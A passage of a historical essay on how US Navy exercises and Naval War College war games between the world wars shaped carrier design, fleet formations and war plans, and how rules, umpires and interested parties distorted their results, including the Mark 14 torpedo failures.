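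The next day, 41 Blue fighters drove off a third strike, but many of them were low on fuel. Tankers and battleships could launch fighters, but only the carrier could land them. At two minutes per landing, 41 aircraft would need 82 minutes, plus six for the carrier to steady into the wind. Seventeen fighters could not land in time and had to ditch, although their pilots survived.

Blue's aircraft then attacked the Orange carrier, dropping 66 bombs and making eight hits, which demolished the flight deck. Under the rules of the time, only a shipyard could repair such damage. Blue had therefore won control of the air, and the Orange aircraft still flying had to ditch as well.

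The loss of the 17 fighters is better evidence than the eight hits. Eight hits from 66 bombs is about one in eight, which lies between the rule book's figures for bombing from up to 8,000 feet (one in six) and up to 12,000 (one in ten), so the rules had largely determined that result before the game began. But no rule specified that a fleet could beat off an attack and then lose its fighters as they waited to land. That resulted from the combined effect of the rules on fuel, landing times and which ships could recover aircraft, once a player had decided to keep as many fighters in the air as possible. The Navy could also check the crucial number, the landing time, at sea without a battle.

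Captain Harris Laning, a surface officer who headed the college's tactics department, also concluded from the games that a fleet in the western Pacific would have to bring very large numbers of aircraft because it could not easily replace those it lost. Jon Scott Logel, a Naval War College professor who took part in the Hoover Institution discussion, says that Laning testified to the General Board in 1924 about how carriers had performed in the games.

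### Two carriers against six

In Tactical Problem II, which the class of 1925 played, two large Blue carriers met six smaller Red (British) ones, with about the same number of aircraft on each side. Blue did about twice as much bombing and put four of the six Red carriers out of action. Red put both Blue carriers out of action, and so kept the only working flight decks.

A hypothetical total of 144 aircraft per side shows why. Blue would have carried 72 on each of its two ships, and Red 24 on each of its six. After Blue lost both decks and Red lost four, Red could still operate 48 aircraft and Blue none. The college found that a large deck was as easy to wreck as a small one, so each successful attack removed half of Blue's air force but only a sixth of Red's. To finish level, Blue would have had to wreck all six Red decks.

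More carriers also shorten the landing queue that caused so much trouble at Siargao. If each carrier lands one aircraft every two minutes, 144 aircraft need 144 minutes to land on two carriers and 48 minutes on six.

One weakness of this arithmetic is that the rules themselves favoured small carriers. If a few bombs wreck any flight deck, the side with more decks will tend to do better. In practice, a large carrier could put up more fighters to defend itself. Small carriers also had to stay close together for their aircraft to attack as one force, so a single search could find them all.

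This mattered to the Navy because its remaining treaty tonnage allowed either three carriers of 23,000 tons or five of 13,800. Its designers estimated that the five would carry only 6 percent more aircraft than the three, so the main argument for building five was the two extra flight decks.

### From the game floor to the fleet

Reeves was at Newport for both games. Friedman is almost certain that he was Blue's air commander at Siargao, and he headed the tactics department when the college played Tactical Problem II. In September 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft, most of which were then on *Langley*. He gave her pilots a questionnaire, the "Thousand and One Questions", which asked among other things how many aircraft the ship could support. In November he told them that he meant to go from eight aircraft to fourteen, and then higher.

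*Langley*'s crew had been lowering each aircraft into the hangar before the next one could land. Reeves had them push it to the front of the flight deck instead, behind a wire barrier that protected the parked aircraft from the next one to land. In December 1925, without the barrier, the ship took 35 minutes to recover and stow ten aircraft, which was considered excellent. That is three and a half minutes each, so the two minutes in the game rules had been generous, and the players had still lost 17 fighters. By August 1926 the time was down to 90 seconds per aircraft.

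Faster landings let a carrier operate more aircraft. If an aircraft can stay up for two hours, a carrier that lands one every two minutes can operate 60 of them, and a carrier that lands one every 90 seconds can operate 80, if it has the space. Parking aircraft on deck provided some of that space. The college then put the new practice into its rules, which allowed a landing every minute in 1929 and every half minute in 1933. According to Friedman, deck parking is why three American carriers at the Battle of Midway in 1942 had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

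Friedman believes the games inspired Reeves, but notes that no record survives of what Reeves thought of either game. Anyone watching *Langley* could have seen that landings were slow, but the ship had only eight aircraft, so it was harder to see why faster landings would be worth more accidents. Reeves had a reason from the Siargao game.

In another study at the college, Lieutenant Forrest Sherman, a future Chief of Naval Operations, moved cardboard aeroplanes around model flight and hangar decks to see how handling aircraft would affect a carrier battle. Both his study and the games suggested that a flight deck should be big enough to park aircraft while others took off and landed. Sherman also called for a new type of deck that a crew could repair quickly after light bombs hit it.

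William Pratt, who would command the Black fleet in the Panama raid two years later, was president of the college in 1927 and used Sherman's study when the Navy asked him how large its next carriers should be. Of the five of his officers who gave a view, two wanted many small carriers, one wanted a few large ones and two preferred a medium size. Pratt reported that, in the games, no way of dividing the treaty tonnage gave the Navy enough aircraft to control the air against Japan's carriers and island airfields together. He suggested three 23,000-ton carriers plus many under 10,000 tons, which the treaty did not limit. The Navy's designers had already ruled out such small carriers, so the General Board seems to have taken his argument for numbers as support for the 13,800-ton ship, and in September 1927 it proposed building five.

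The Navy built only one of the five, *Ranger*, and her design shows the risk of relying on games alone. Pratt had reported that carriers needed speed as well as numbers, but the games did not settle how much of one to give up for the other. *Ranger*'s designers chose numbers, leaving out most of her armour and accepting 29.6 knots instead of the 33 of *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which had not yet entered service. *Saratoga*'s raid on Panama then suggested that they had chosen wrongly. Friedman writes that by 1931, before *Ranger* was complete, nobody liked her. The college, now under Laning, used both the games and experience at sea to argue for faster and better-protected ships, and the Navy built *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*.

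These ships did inherit one useful feature from *Ranger*, a light wooden flight deck on a steel framework. When aviators asked for a way to repair bomb damage on board, the designers replied that a crew could spike steel plates over the holes. The 1928 game rules had allowed a crew 20 days for a temporary repair after one large bomb hit. The 1937 rules allowed 12 hours if there were fewer than two large hits. *Enterprise*'s crew later patched her repeatedly, which kept her fighting in 1942 when the Navy had few other carriers in the Pacific. The games had made the problem obvious, but the designers also chose a light deck to save weight high up in the ship.

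The circular formation is the clearest example of an idea moving from the games to the fleet. Fleets usually cruised in columns arranged in a rectangle, which were easy to keep in order but awkward to turn. Commander Roscoe MacFall, a student, arranged his ships in rings instead, possibly for the first time in a game of November 1922. Laning noticed that a huge fleet could then change direction without confusion, and the rings also protected it on every side. One of MacFall's classmates, Chester Nimitz, left Newport to become an aide to the commander of the U.S. Fleet and persuaded him to try the idea. By 1930 the formation was standard. MacFall had meant it for cruising, not battle, but it suited carriers under air attack very well.

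### The game that changed the war plan

The most important result concerned dry docks. American planners had expected the fleet to steam straight from Hawaii to the Philippines at the start of a war, an idea officers called the "through ticket to Manila". Operations IV, the big game of 1933, tested this idea. Orange attacked the Blue fleet on its way through the Japanese-held islands, and the two sides fought a large but inconclusive battle. Blue was still the stronger side and reached Dumanquilas Bay in the southern Philippines, but torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships.

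Captain Wilbur van Auken, the head of research, explained that the damaged ships were afloat only because their pumps were running, and that the bay had no dry dock. Japan's battleships were damaged too, but they could go home for repairs and return. Japan would then have the stronger fleet in the Far East, just as if it had won the battle. Planners could have used Lanchester's law to work out who was ahead after the fighting, but it leaves out repairs. A Fleet Problem could not have shown this either, because the Navy would not torpedo its own battleships in an exercise.

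The college's president sent van Auken's analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations, the only such case Friedman found in the war planners' files. The planners switched to a step-by-step advance, in which the fleet would capture islands and build up bases as it went. In 1935 General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's chief of staff, signed a joint plan that no longer included the relief of the Philippines. From that year on, the big games always included the capture of an island base, although the college had by then lost much of its influence.

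It is harder to say how much of this was due to one game. Army students at Newport had apparently doubted for some time that the Philippines could hold out until the fleet arrived. In his book, Friedman writes that the game "appears" to have been the crucial blow to the old plan. In the Hoover Institution discussion he goes further, saying that the Chief of Naval Operations reacted to van Auken's account by changing the plan. His most persuasive point is that giving up the Philippines, even temporarily, was politically painful, and the planners would have struggled to get it accepted without a worked example of the alternative.

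### Did the games favour unproven technology?

Many officers in the fleet distrusted the games. They thought the results were artificial, or even rigged in favour of impractical technology. They knew the faults of real aircraft from working with them, and the game rules deliberately reduced some of those faults to represent what might be possible within a few years.

Friedman accepts that experienced officers were probably a better guide than the games to ships and weapons they had used for years. But nobody had experience of a large air battle at sea, and aircraft were changing quickly, so he thinks the games' unrealistic allowance for aircraft was "more virtue than vice."

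His reply has the benefit of hindsight, since carrier aircraft did improve. The games' record on the flight-deck cruiser is less flattering. Pratt promoted this cruiser with a short flight deck as a way around the treaty limits, and it did very well in the games of 1931, though the college admitted that it could not judge whether such a ship was feasible. In 1934 Reeves, who now commanded the fleet and wanted as many aircraft as he could get, opposed it because a 200-foot flight deck would restrict flying to "an intolerable extent." The Navy never built one. Large flying boats also did well as bombers in the games, but by 1941 they could no longer compete with modern fighters. The games did not favour every novelty, since airships proved so vulnerable to enemy fighters that they did not seem worth having.

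The fleet's objection is therefore sound when someone uses a game to argue that a technology will work, but it has much less force when the question is what would follow if it did. Siargao could not show whether the Navy would ever have 60 fighters to protect a convoy, but it did show that a fleet with that many would need a faster way to land them.

Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war, said afterwards that the games had at some point reproduced nearly everything that happened in the Pacific except the kamikaze attacks. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because the college played many different scenarios over two decades, including several wars against Britain. Some were bound to resemble the real war, and an officer in 1935 could not have known which ones.

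In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Logel argues that the games succeeded as experience rather than prediction, because they gave officers "habits of mind" for making decisions under uncertainty. He cites a speech to the college's graduating class five days before Pearl Harbor, in which Nimitz praised the college for having "strengthened and regularized" their reasoning. This fits the earlier remark well, since officers who had met many kinds of trouble on the game floor would find the war more familiar. But it doesn't account for Van Auken's warning about dry docks, a specific finding about a weakness in the Navy's own plan that was on paper eight years before the war.

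## How were results bent by rules, umpires and interested parties?

Captain van Auken could establish as fact whether Dumanquilas Bay had a dry dock, but the torpedo damage to most of Blue's battleships was open to argument because it came from the rules of the game. Every exercise and war game mixed facts with rulings, and people had different reasons to bend the rulings. Umpires wanted to keep an exercise going, planners wanted to save fuel and avoid accidents, and some officers had a weapon or a budget to protect.

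*Wotan's Workshop* (McCue, 2005), a study of military experiments before the Second World War, distinguishes experiments from demonstrations, which helps in judging how much these distortions matter. An experiment has more than one possible outcome, and the experimenters decide in advance what each would mean, whereas a demonstration can turn out only one way. The Fleet Problems were partly experiments but also training, and a ruling that helps with training can ruin an experiment.

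### Keeping the carriers in play

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the umpires of Fleet Problem IX should have ruled *Lexington* sunk when Black's battleships caught her in January 1929. They ruled her heavily damaged instead so that she could stay in the exercise. This made sense as training, since her crew would have learned little by watching.

The umpires were just as lenient with *Saratoga*, which launched another 13 aircraft after her "sinkings", according to McCue. When the two carriers later fought each other with guns, both should already have been out of the exercise. Anyone who looked only at those later events would have overestimated a carrier's chances near battleships. Admiral Wiley avoided this mistake and emphasized the danger to both ships in his report. In Fleet Problem XIV, four years later, *Lexington* blundered between two battleships, and this time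 the umpires ruled her sunk.

The cruiser *Detroit* also distorted the same exercise by reporting to her old commander, Vice Admiral Taylor, after she had changed sides. The umpires' speed limit kept *Lexington* from using *Detroit*'s reports, so the two distortions partly cancelled out. The cheating does not weaken the case for the raid, which succeeded even though the defenders had an informer next to the carrier. But it makes the evidence about scouting unreliable, because nobody can tell whether Taylor's own patrols would have kept track of *Saratoga* overnight. Later accounts can hide this problem. McCue's summary, for example, mentions only that *Detroit* followed *Saratoga* into the night, which a reader would naturally credit to Blue's scouts.

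Some officers defended a certain amount of cheating on the grounds that exercises are so constrained that breaking the rules may be the only chance to practise the inventiveness that war demands. McCue quotes the saying "If you ain't cheating, you ain't trying," but rejects this reasoning for experiments, which are hard enough to design when everyone is honest. He illustrates the problem with a story that Dwight Eisenhower, then a colonel, told about the Army's large manoeuvres of 1941. An umpire had flagged a bridge as destroyed, but a corporal marched his squad across it anyway. When the umpire shouted at him, the corporal replied that they were swimming. One of the main findings of those manoeuvres was how much destroyed bridges could affect a battle, and the Army would have missed it if every squad had done the same.

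### Danger, cost and time

Massed night attacks were too dangerous to practise at sea because ships running fast without lights could collide, and a peacetime admiral would have had to answer for any deaths. The exercises therefore revealed little about what a navy could do at night, and umpires could not fill the gap because they had no attack to judge.

To save money, the planners started some exercises with the fleets already close together, which created a different problem. McCue distinguishes a fair fight, in which the search area is small enough for either side to win, from a fair test, in which it is as large as the searchers would face in war. In 1921, airships searched for the old battleship *Iowa*, which was steaming at six knots under radio control somewhere off a stretch of coast that the searchers knew was about 100 miles long. They found her, and the Army airman William Mitchell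 concluded that ships were "very easy to find." The scouts in the Fleet Problems had much more trouble finding ships, and McCue writes that the war confirmed their experience. By the same standard, starting two fleets near each other made an exercise a worse test, although it gave officers a better fight.

Constructive forces also saved money, but they introduced a bias that the planners apparently did not notice. A single aircraft is harder to spot than the squadron it represents. As McCue points out, this favours the attacker, even if the umpires estimate the bomb damage correctly. *Oklahoma*'s aircraft in 1923 and *Aroostook*'s in 1929 both had this advantage over the defenders of the Gatun spillway.

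Exercises also had to end on time. The Army's manoeuvres of 1941 had four main phases, and two of them ran out of time before either side had won. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) reprints an essay on this problem by Robert Rubel of the Naval War College. He writes that a military game has to finish in a fixed number of days, whereas chess lasts until someone wins. If play is slow, the director usually skips ahead, and the umpires assume the decisions the players would have made in the meantime. The rest of the game is then partly "a sort of story told by the umpires." Newport's month-long games had more time than most, but they still had to fit into an academic year.

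### The fight over hit rates

In February 1921 a congressman asked Admiral Sims whether many officers shared his belief in aircraft. Sims replied that the War College was about to find out by having half the college command a fleet with carriers like Britain's and the other half a fleet of battleships. "The battle will be decided in accordance with rules," he said, and once the college had decided on the rules, he could tell the committee which side most people favoured.

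Horwood and Price take this as a sign of an open mind, since Sims did not claim to know how the game would end. But his answer also shows how much power the people who wrote the rules would have. At the same hearing, Sims admitted that torpedoes dropped from aircraft did not yet work well, because hitting the water could break them or knock out their gyroscopes. He was confident that American engineers would soon build one that could survive a drop of 30 to 50 feet. He also thought that a fleet could stop a torpedo attack by destroyers but not one by aircraft. An honest officer could have defended basing the rules on the torpedo of 1921, which would have made torpedo planes a nuisance, or on the one Sims expected, which would have made them decisive.

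According to StrategyPage's review of Nofi's book, advocates of aircraft and submarines wanted the rules to give their weapons both higher hit rates and more damage per hit. These multiply, so doubling both would make a weapon four times as destructive in the exercises without any change to the real one. This explains why the arguments were so fierce. The college's own hit rate for dive bombing fell from 80 percent in 1929 to 16 percent in 1937, so ten bombers would have scored eight hits under the first rule and one or two under the second.

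The people who controlled the rules did not always favour the new weapon. Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, who organised the Army's 1941 manoeuvres, strongly believed in antitank guns. In Louisiana a large traditional force faced a smaller armoured one, under rules that arguably made antitank weapons too effective and too hard to destroy. The rules even counted the .50-calibre machine gun as an antitank weapon, although its bullets could no longer penetrate tank armour. The traditional force won the first phase. McNair did not correct the rules for the next round, in the Carolinas. Umpires there also let infantry destroy tanks with hand grenades, represented by small bags of flour, even though under an existing rule a tank neutralised any infantry within 100 yards.

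McCue suspects that the organisers wanted to debunk the claims made for tanks, though he warns against reading too much into the evidence. Even so, the Army's armoured units learned from these exercises that they could not operate without infantry beside them. The rules had not simply built in that result, and nearly every army in the war came to the same conclusion.

### Bombing *Indiana* and *Ostfriesland*

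The most public dispute was over two sets of bombing tests. Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, of the Army Air Service, wanted a single air force independent of the Army and the Navy. Britain had created one in 1918, and it had taken over the Royal Navy's aircraft. American naval officers were determined not to lose theirs. Both sides therefore knew that testing bombs against ships would also bear on who should own the aircraft.

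In November 1920 the Navy tested bombs and gunfire on its retired battleship *Indiana*. It measured bombing accuracy and damage separately. Aircraft dropped dummy bombs full of sand, and the Navy then set off explosives on the ship where the dummies had landed. The official report concluded that the experiment pointed to the "improbability" of bombs destroying a modern battleship or putting it completely out of action. Leaked photographs then showed massive damage to *Indiana*. Mitchell argued that the conditions had been so artificial that they amounted to deceit intended to discredit aircraft as weapons against ships.

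An article from the U.S. Naval Institute supports him and calls the test "rigged". It adds that, by some accounts, the Navy counted only about a quarter of the actual hits. A footnote bases this fraction on two reported figures, the 11 percent that the Navy scored and the 40 percent that it should have scored. The article does not say who arrived at the 40 percent or how, so this is weak evidence of fraud.

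Horwood and Price defend the Navy. They describe the official report as long and meticulous, and say that nothing in it disputes that bombs could damage ships. The explosive charges were heavier than any bomb a ship-based aircraft could then have carried to the target, and the accuracy of the dummy bombs impressed the Navy. By their account, the test favored carrier aircraft. But they rely heavily on War College files, which are better evidence of what naval officers told each other than of whether they were fair in public.

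Using sand-filled dummy bombs was probably the least suspicious part of the test. Dropping them was a cheap and safe way to measure accuracy, and the Navy could then choose where to set off its charges and examine the effect of each. The conclusion was weaker than the method, because damage to an outdated ship could not prove that a modern one would survive, and a charge on the deck could not show what a bomb does when it explodes in the water beside the hull.

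Mitchell used the congressional hearing of February 1921 to press for a second test, and that summer the two services dropped live bombs on surrendered German warships in public view. The largest target was the battleship *Ostfriesland*. The attackers started with small bombs and moved to larger ones over two days, and Navy inspectors boarded the ship during a pause on the second day. McCue gives the following counts.

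| Bombs | Number dropped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First day, 230 lb | 33 | Nine hits, but only two exploded, and weakly |
| First day, 550 and 600 lb | 19 | Five hits and a near miss; one hit and the near miss exploded, and several major leaks began |
| Second day, 1,000 lb | 5 | Three hits and two near misses; inspectors found great damage, but the hits had not made the hull leak |
| Second day, 2,000 lb | 6, then one more as the ship went down | Three hits or very near misses; the ship sank |

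Horwood and Price also count seven of the largest bombs, but say that none hit the ship directly and that the combined underwater damage sank her.

The sinking made Mitchell famous but kept the Navy from learning much of what it had hoped to learn. He had gone on bombing past an agreed point, and *Ostfriesland* now lay under 300 feet of water, where nobody could examine her hull. *Lessons of the Bombing*, an anonymous paper in the War College's files, complained that the public thought the only aim was to find out whether aircraft could sink ships. The Navy also wanted to know what each type of bomb did to each class of ship, and how well aircraft could find and hit a moving one. Ship designers would want to see where a near miss had broken the hull, and the officers who wrote the game rules at Newport would presumably have liked a measured figure for how many such bombs a battleship could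 take. Horwood and Price call the sinking "technically useless", which goes a little too far, since the earlier inspection had found that bombs could wreck a ship's upper works without making her leak.

Mitchell declared that air power had made battleships obsolete, but the test could not support so broad a claim. *Ostfriesland* was stationary and had no crew to control the damage. Leaks that started on the first day let in water all night, so the ship was already low in the water when the heaviest bombs fell. McCue adds that aircraft did sink ships in the Second World War, but not by dropping heavy bombs on them in level flight, as Mitchell's crews had done. He allows that this test, too, may have been rigged.

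The two services' joint report was more careful than either Mitchell or the *Indiana* report. It said that, as far as anyone knew, no aircraft big enough to carry a bomb effective against a major ship had yet flown from a carrier at sea, but that one probably would. It kept the battleship as the main type of warship and called the carrier "essential to the highest efficiency of the fleet." Horwood and Price say that the Navy already had no doubt that a large enough bomb could sink any ship. That claim is hard to reconcile with the *Indiana* report's conclusion, unless that report meant only the bombs that naval aircraft could carry at the time.

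Both sides tried to influence public opinion. In 1925, when Mitchell faced a court martial for his attacks on his superiors, naval intelligence gave officers a file of material on naval aviation and the case against a united air force. The material was meant for audiences such as newspaper owners and Rotary clubs.

### An exercise meant to alarm

The Atlantic Fleet's summer exercise of 1915 exaggerated a danger. Its planners wanted to embarrass the Secretary of the Navy and win a bigger fleet. Peeks connects the exercise with a rupture between naval officers and their civilian superiors, and with how the Navy used its German counterpart.

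The 1915 exercise was a demonstration in McCue's sense, because an unexpected Blue victory would have defeated its purpose. The Fleet Problems often had a weak Blue fleet too, so that alone is not a sign of manipulation, but an unexpected Blue victory in those exercises would have been welcome. The 1915 outcome was evidence of what the planners wanted from Congress, but would have been poor evidence of how the fleet would do in a war.

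The later exercises were subject to similar but milder pressures. Yarnell may well have been right to ask for more carriers, but his evidence deserves the same scrutiny as a battleship admiral's.

### Midway and Millennium Challenge

A well-known story about rigged games concerns the Japanese navy's planning games before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The umpires ruled that land-based American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was directing the games, overruled them, reducing the losses to one carrier and letting the other take part in the next stage, the invasion of New Caledonia and Fiji. In the popular version, Ugaki dismissed a warning of the disaster that followed.

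Wong's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* contrasts this with the view of Peter Perla, a leading writer on war games. Perla agrees that the games were "almost certainly biased." But American B-17 bombers had already attacked the Japanese carriers several times without a hit, so Ugaki had some reason to think the umpires' ruling too harsh. The more important warning from the games was that American ships might ambush the Japanese from the north. Ugaki repeated it, but the officers who carried out the operation ignored it.

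Ugaki's decision also closely resembled the American umpires' decision on *Lexington* in 1929. Both decisions put a carrier back into play so that the event could continue. This does little harm if everyone remembers why the ship is still there and takes the original danger seriously.

Commander Minoru Genda, an air officer with the carrier force, had a different complaint. He told American interrogators after the war that Captain Chiaki Matsuda, who played the American commander, had not behaved like an American. Matsuda did not bring his fleet out for a decisive battle, and Genda thought this might have misled the planners. Genda had helped prepare the attack on Pearl Harbor and had reason to blame someone else for a later defeat, but his point is still serious, because accurate umpiring cannot correct for an opposing player who makes choices the real enemy would not.

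In the usual account of the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, commanding the Red side, sank much of the Blue fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers are then said to have refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. Rubel's essay in Weuve and colleagues, written the following year, supports only the setting. He describes a large field exercise with a Red team, a control cell and computer-generated forces, and cites it as an early attempt to simulate networks, but he doesn't mention a sunken fleet. If the story is accurate, the restrictions matter more than the refloating. Refloating ships, as umpires had done with *Lexington*, lets training continue. But once the organisers stop Red from using the moves that worked, Blue's later success is no longer evidence that its plan was good.

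### The umpire as a player

Weuve and colleagues, war game designers from the Naval War College and the research organisation CNA, have tried to explain why such failures keep happening. They define a pathology as anything that stops a game from meeting a goal it could have met. One sign that a game's outcome is fixed, they write, is that the game breaks when someone plays to win. They also warn against "hand-waving", in which an umpire allows or forbids something without recording why, and against analysts who announce that a game has validated a concept. They think a game can raise issues but cannot prove lessons. They admit that they began by listing failures they remembered, so their catalogue is a guide to what can go wrong but little evidence of how often it does.

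Stephen Downes-Martin, one of the group, went further in *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2011), arguing that umpires are the most powerful players in a game about a new kind of conflict. In traditional battles, umpires know from physics and long experience what might happen, and only have to choose among the possibilities, perhaps by rolling dice. When the conflict is new, they first have to decide what is possible, then what happened, and then how much of it to tell the players. They know no more than the players do, a difficulty shared by anyone who judges an AI model's work on a problem nobody has solved. In a later article of the same name (Downes-Martin, 2013), he identifies the belief that umpires are impartial controllers as a main reason why games about new problems give unreliable results.

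Downes-Martin thinks choosing senior experts as umpires can make things worse. He cites psychological research in which experienced people were overconfident about events outside their control, and the least competent people did not realise how little they knew. The interwar Navy, whose umpires were experts on gunfire but not on bombs, fits his argument fairly well.

McCue finds it puzzling that the Fleet Problems picked out the main issues of carrier warfare when nobody knew much about how bombs damage ships. One possible explanation is that some conclusions depend much less than others on the exact rule the umpires used. Suppose that twelve dive bombers attack, that two hits will close a carrier's flight deck, and that eight will sink a battleship. If 80 percent of the bombs hit, the bombers score about ten hits and can do either. If only 16 percent hit, they score about two, which still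 closes the flight deck but leaves the battleship afloat. An officer could therefore have learned from a badly wrong rule that the carrier that strikes first will probably win, but not whether aircraft would replace battleships.

Downes-Martin recommends that analysts study umpires as they study players, recording what the umpires believed and why they ruled as they did. He also wants games to focus on what people believe, because he thinks beliefs carry over into real life better than decisions do. A 2009 nuclear war game did focus on beliefs, but it did not analyse its umpires, so it provides no evidence on whether studying them works.

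Rubel, in Weuve and colleagues, proposes a simpler remedy. He accepts that an umpire sometimes has to assume a capability that does not exist yet, as happened in the Newport games, and asks only that someone write the assumption down. Otherwise it can stay in use for years after it has stopped being true. In one large game for students from several war colleges, Rubel and his colleagues used a computer simulation to judge the results, and the officers commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining about the simulation's results. After a long search, the staff found that the program made Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 percent effective at night. Someone had written that rule before pilots had night-vision goggles, and no one had removed it in any update since.

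## What did the exercises and games fail to show?

The officers in Rubel's war game complained about the night-flying rule because its results looked wrong, but several larger errors in the interwar Navy went unnoticed by nearly everyone until the war. Some were false negatives, in which a test misses a real capability. Others were false positives, in which a test, or the people who rely on it, overstates what something can do.

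### A torpedo with one live test

The best-known false positive was the Mark 14, the newest American submarine torpedo in 1941, with its secret magnetic exploder, the Mark 6. Older torpedoes exploded when they hit the side of a ship, where ship designers had been adding protection. The Mark 6 sensed the change in the earth's magnetic field near a steel hull and was meant to set off the charge beneath it, where one explosion could break the ship in two.

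The Bureau of Ordnance tested the exploder on an old submarine off Newport in May 1926. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's own history of the war, the first shot sank her, and the Navy never tested the exploder destructively again before the war. Frank Blazich of the National Museum of American History writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Navy fired two torpedoes, and that the first passed under the submarine without exploding. If he is right, the weapon failed half of its live tests. Friedman calls the test "unintentionally deceptive". On either account, the Navy could learn from one explosion that the exploder could work, but not how often it would.

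The engineers at Newport did most of their later testing at a single magnetic latitude, although a hull's effect on the exploder varies with distance from the earth's poles. They also kept the device secret from the fleet, which received a dummy version until the summer of 1941.

The torpedo also ran about ten feet too deep, which fleet practice failed to reveal. Crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target, to avoid damaging either one, and nobody measured how far under they went. Engineers measured depth with a recorder inside the torpedo. But the recorder and the depth control both relied on water pressure, and both were in places where the pressure was misleading, so the recorder showed the torpedo at its set depth when it was running deeper. When shots through nets indicated a different depth, the engineers trusted the recorder. In 1938, practice torpedoes fired off California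 in water 90 feet deep surfaced with mud on their noses, but the bureau's investigator put more weight on signs of poor maintenance.

During the war the defects appeared one at a time, because each had concealed the next. The bureau confirmed the depth error in August 1942. Once crews corrected for it, they noticed torpedoes exploding too early. Submariners thought this happened to about 10 percent of their shots, and the bureau thought no more than 2 percent. Admiral Nimitz had the magnetic device switched off in mid-1943. Torpedoes then relied on the contact trigger, whose firing pin often jammed on a square hit. That July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions, and the tanker stayed afloat. According to Blazich, the exploder became reliable in October 1943, 22 months into the war.

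The cause was an untested component, and better umpires would not have found it, because an umpire who rules that a torpedo has sunk a ship assumes that it runs at the right depth and explodes. But ordinary fleet practice might have revealed the exploder's faults. Practice torpedoes passed under ships, as the magnetic device required, and *Torpedoes* points out that the fleet could have tested it many times this way if the bureau had issued it earlier. In 1943 the bureau's chief, Admiral Blandy, ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

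### Submarines that had to stay hidden

Holwitt (2017) writes in *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic* that the Fleet Problems left the Navy with "dangerous misperceptions" about submarines. Hoffman explains in *The American Wolf Packs* how this happened. Aircraft seemed to find submarines easily in the exercises, and in 1932 they "sank" four out of five. Officers concluded that a submarine had to avoid detection above all, and before the war the commander in Asia threatened to remove any captain whose periscope was sighted in a drill. Captains therefore learned to attack from under water, aiming by sound alone, although their sound equipment was hardly good enough. They did not practise night attacks because the Navy considered them unsafe, even though German submarines were already using them successfully.

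The officer who took command of the Pacific submarines in January 1941 gave a different account in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. He recalled that his crews doubted aircraft could do them much harm until he had planes drop small firecracker bombs on them. In good conditions an airman could see a submarine 125 feet down, but in peacetime crews seldom dived below 100 feet. They had also neglected escape tactics.

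Aircraft were therefore a real danger to submarines at the depths where they usually exercised. The mistake was to count a sighting as a sinking. If a captain may lose his command the first time someone sees his periscope, the Navy cannot learn how often a submarine would escape by diving deep and turning. The error came partly from safety rules and partly from how officers scored success. It made aircraft look more effective than they were (a false positive) and submarines look less effective than they were (a false negative).

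Hoffman reports that American submarines in the Pacific made 350 patrols in 1942 and sank 180 ships, totaling 725,000 tons. German submarines had sunk that much in two months in the North Atlantic. Caution contributed to the poor American result, but so did bad torpedoes and a shortage of boats.

The exercises did help improve submarine design. In the 1920s they showed that existing submarines were too slow to keep up with the fleet, so commanders sent the boats far ahead. Later exercises persuaded the Navy that submarines should operate alone. By 1931, submarine officers were asking for boats that could carry at least two months of fuel, food and weapons. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, this cycle of trials and redesign had produced excellent submarines by 1941. The Navy had wanted them to scout for the fleet, but their range and endurance also suited them to attacking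 merchant ships far from home.

### The missing war on trade

Submariners made up 2 percent of the Navy's manpower and accounted for 55 percent of Japan's shipping losses, according to Hoffman. He says the Navy had "never gamed" a submarine campaign against shipping, which is a slight overstatement. Friedman lists games from 1935 to 1939 in which American cruisers and submarines raided Japanese shipping, mainly to draw warships away from the main fleet. But he agrees that the Naval War College never played a large-scale submarine war on Japanese trade.

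International rules required a raider to stop a merchant ship, search it and take its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine has no room for another ship's crew, and the games showed that it could not attack trade successfully under these rules. Some games therefore included unrestricted submarine attacks, but only as part of a diversion. The next step would have been to play a full unrestricted campaign, but Germany's campaign of this kind had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and early proposals to put one in the American war plan had failed for that reason.

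The full campaign was therefore probably missing from the exercises and games because most officers shared an assumption about what their country would allow. Some questioned it before the war. In the spring of 1939, strategists at Newport proposed "war zones" around the fleet, intending to use them to attack Japanese shipping without restrictions. Hoffman writes that senior leaders accepted the need for unrestricted warfare well before Pearl Harbor but did little to train crews for it. Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, ordered unrestricted warfare on the afternoon of the attack.

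Craig Felker, a historian of the Fleet Problems, offers another explanation, which Captain Roncolato summarises for the U.S. Naval Institute. Felker argues that the Navy overlooked what submarines could do to a country's economy because it concentrated on winning control of the sea in battle. This fits the exercises better than the games, because a Fleet Problem lasted days or weeks and a blockade takes years to work. A month-long game at Newport could have simulated those years, so the political explanation seems stronger there.

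The games made the opposite mistake about Japan's submarines, overstating their effect. In 1932 the college's president, Harris Laning, wrote that Orange submarines had often been decisive. The Naval Submarine League's *Will America's SSN's Make the Same Mistake* reports that Japanese submarines sank 184 merchant ships and 15 warships in the war, while American submarines sank 1,079 and 201. It quotes the Japanese admiral Fukudome as saying that his navy "expected too much from its submarines."

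This gap exists partly because Japanese submarine captains generally chose to ignore merchant ships and saved their attacks for battleships and carriers. The American mistake also did some good, because the Navy fitted its new destroyers with sonar to protect the fleet from Japanese submarines and later used those ships against German submarines in the Atlantic. But equipment was not enough. StrategyPage's review of Nofi's book says the fleet's training was very good except in convoys and anti-submarine warfare.

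### Night battles

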